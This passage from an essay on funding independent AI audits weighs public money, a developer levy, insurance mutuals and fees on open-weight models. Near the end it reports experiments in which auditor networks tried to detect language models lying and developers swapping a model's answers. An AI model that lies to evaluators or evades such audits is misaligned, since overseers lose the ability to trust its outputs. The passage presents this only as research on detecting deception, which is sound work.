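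These objections are much weaker for work that no developer has a good reason to fund, such as shared testing methods, repeat tests of important results and research on dangers to third parties. Public funding for this work could add to what companies already spend instead of replacing it.

Countries can also free-ride on one another. British taxpayers fund tests that also protect people in Kenya and Brazil, but they have little reason to fund as much testing as would be worthwhile for the whole world. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from poorer parts of the world are underrepresented both among evaluators and in what evaluators study. If each government paid only for its own testing, many of the people at risk would have little say over which dangers are tested for.

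### A levy

A compulsory levy charges developers but gives someone else control of the money. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the law would require developers to pay in advance into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators, and a public body would approve the budget. Businesses that use AI would also contribute once evaluators started examining their systems.

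Several existing arrangements resemble parts of this plan.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it shows | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oversight board for company auditors | Companies and stockbrokers, through a compulsory fee | A law can make an industry fund its own oversight | The fee pays for overseeing auditors, while companies still hire their own |
| Expert reviews ordered by Britain's financial regulator | The company under review | A regulator can appoint the reviewer and send the company the bill | The regulator sometimes lets the company appoint the reviewer |
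| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | A company can give up day-to-day control of money it has provided | The board depends on Meta to top up the trust |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Fees can vary with a company's size | Brands choose whether to join |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and carmakers | Public and private money can support the same research | Separate committees are needed to keep funders away from the results |

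Developers could not opt out of a levy the way customers could opt out of a shared audit. If the levy rose with revenue, developers would probably pass part of it on to customers through higher prices, which seems fair, since customers benefit from the model.

Kalkar and colleagues also want to set aside part of the fund to repeat tests and investigate incidents. Neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

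The administrator could still become too friendly with the industry or too hostile to it. Developers would lobby over the budget even if they could not choose an auditor, and evaluators would want more and larger audits. Publishing the accounts and rotating auditors would help, but an administrator with sole control of the money would still be an obvious target for pressure.

Trout instead proposes requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers. Unlike the administrator of a levy, the insurer would lose money if it misjudged a developer. With a mutual, the developers would own the insurer that was supposed to discipline them, but each would have a reason to stop the others from taking risks at its expense.

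### When nobody is selling the model

These arrangements work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to tax and cannot add the cost of an audit to the price. It may also be in another country, or have closed down by the time someone discovers a danger. A warning after release does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

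*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that liability should fall first on whoever adapts an open model for a particular purpose, because that choice creates new risks. This would work for a hospital that turns an open model into a diagnostic tool, but not for a criminal who removes the safeguards in secret.

A government could instead charge the developer a fee before release, based on the cost of training the model. A 1% fee on a model trained with $100 million of computing power would raise $1 million, even if the developer never sold anything. A large company that gives its model away to attract customers to its other products could easily pay the fee. A university might not be able to, so the government could subsidise or waive the fee for small projects while still paying for the test.

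Brundage and colleagues found that developers of open models have been inconsistent about seeking outside assessment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was an exception. Before its release, outside experts commented on OpenAI's assessment of whether further training could make the model more dangerous. A customer testing the finished product might not have asked that question, since it concerns how other people could change the model.

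Open models have an advantage for public testing because evaluators can examine the weights without the developer's permission, and anyone can repeat their work. Evaluators may still lack the training data and internal records, but taxpayers' money would buy more independent evidence about an open model than about one whose developer could refuse access.

### The disagreements that decide who should pay

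Whether developers should pay depends partly on whether an auditor can stay independent of the company that funds it. Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. If independence requires only that a developer cannot choose, dismiss or reward its auditor, a levy on developers can fund the audits. If any industry money puts too much pressure on auditors, the funding must come from the public or from donors. The Gujarat trial, which combined a central fund with assigned auditors, supports the first view. But outside donors helped to run it, so it doesn't show how auditors would behave if the industry paid into the fund.

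People also disagree about how much of the harm would fall on non-customers. Suppose an audit programme costs $30 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If half of that harm would fall on customers, they have $50 million at stake, enough to justify paying for the programme through higher prices. If only a tenth would, they have $10 million at stake, which is less than the programme costs, so it needs a levy or taxes. Who should pay also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the $1 trillion accident in the earlier example had a yearly chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would rise from $100 million a year to $10 billion, far more than most customers' ordinary losses. Someone who thinks catastrophes are very unlikely can therefore reasonably leave much more to the market than someone who doesn't.

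The remaining disagreement is about how much evaluators can learn from outside a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings they could see, how many questions they could ask and how much computing power they had. Extra questions and computing power helped more than inside access when the task was to estimate whether a simple model treated two groups differently, but inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another one.

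Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the auditors could detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one internal layer of a model helped a lot, but seeing more layers added little. When the auditors faced kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training, more computing power helped, but more access didn't always. These were small, controlled experiments, and better auditing methods might need fewer resources. The results still suggest that buyers and governments can make up for some missing access to a model's internals by spending more, but not for every question.

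Anyone can pay for outside testing without the developer's cooperation, but if outside testing isn't enough, a funder also needs a right of access. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A larger budget could have paid for more researchers, but not for access to that model.
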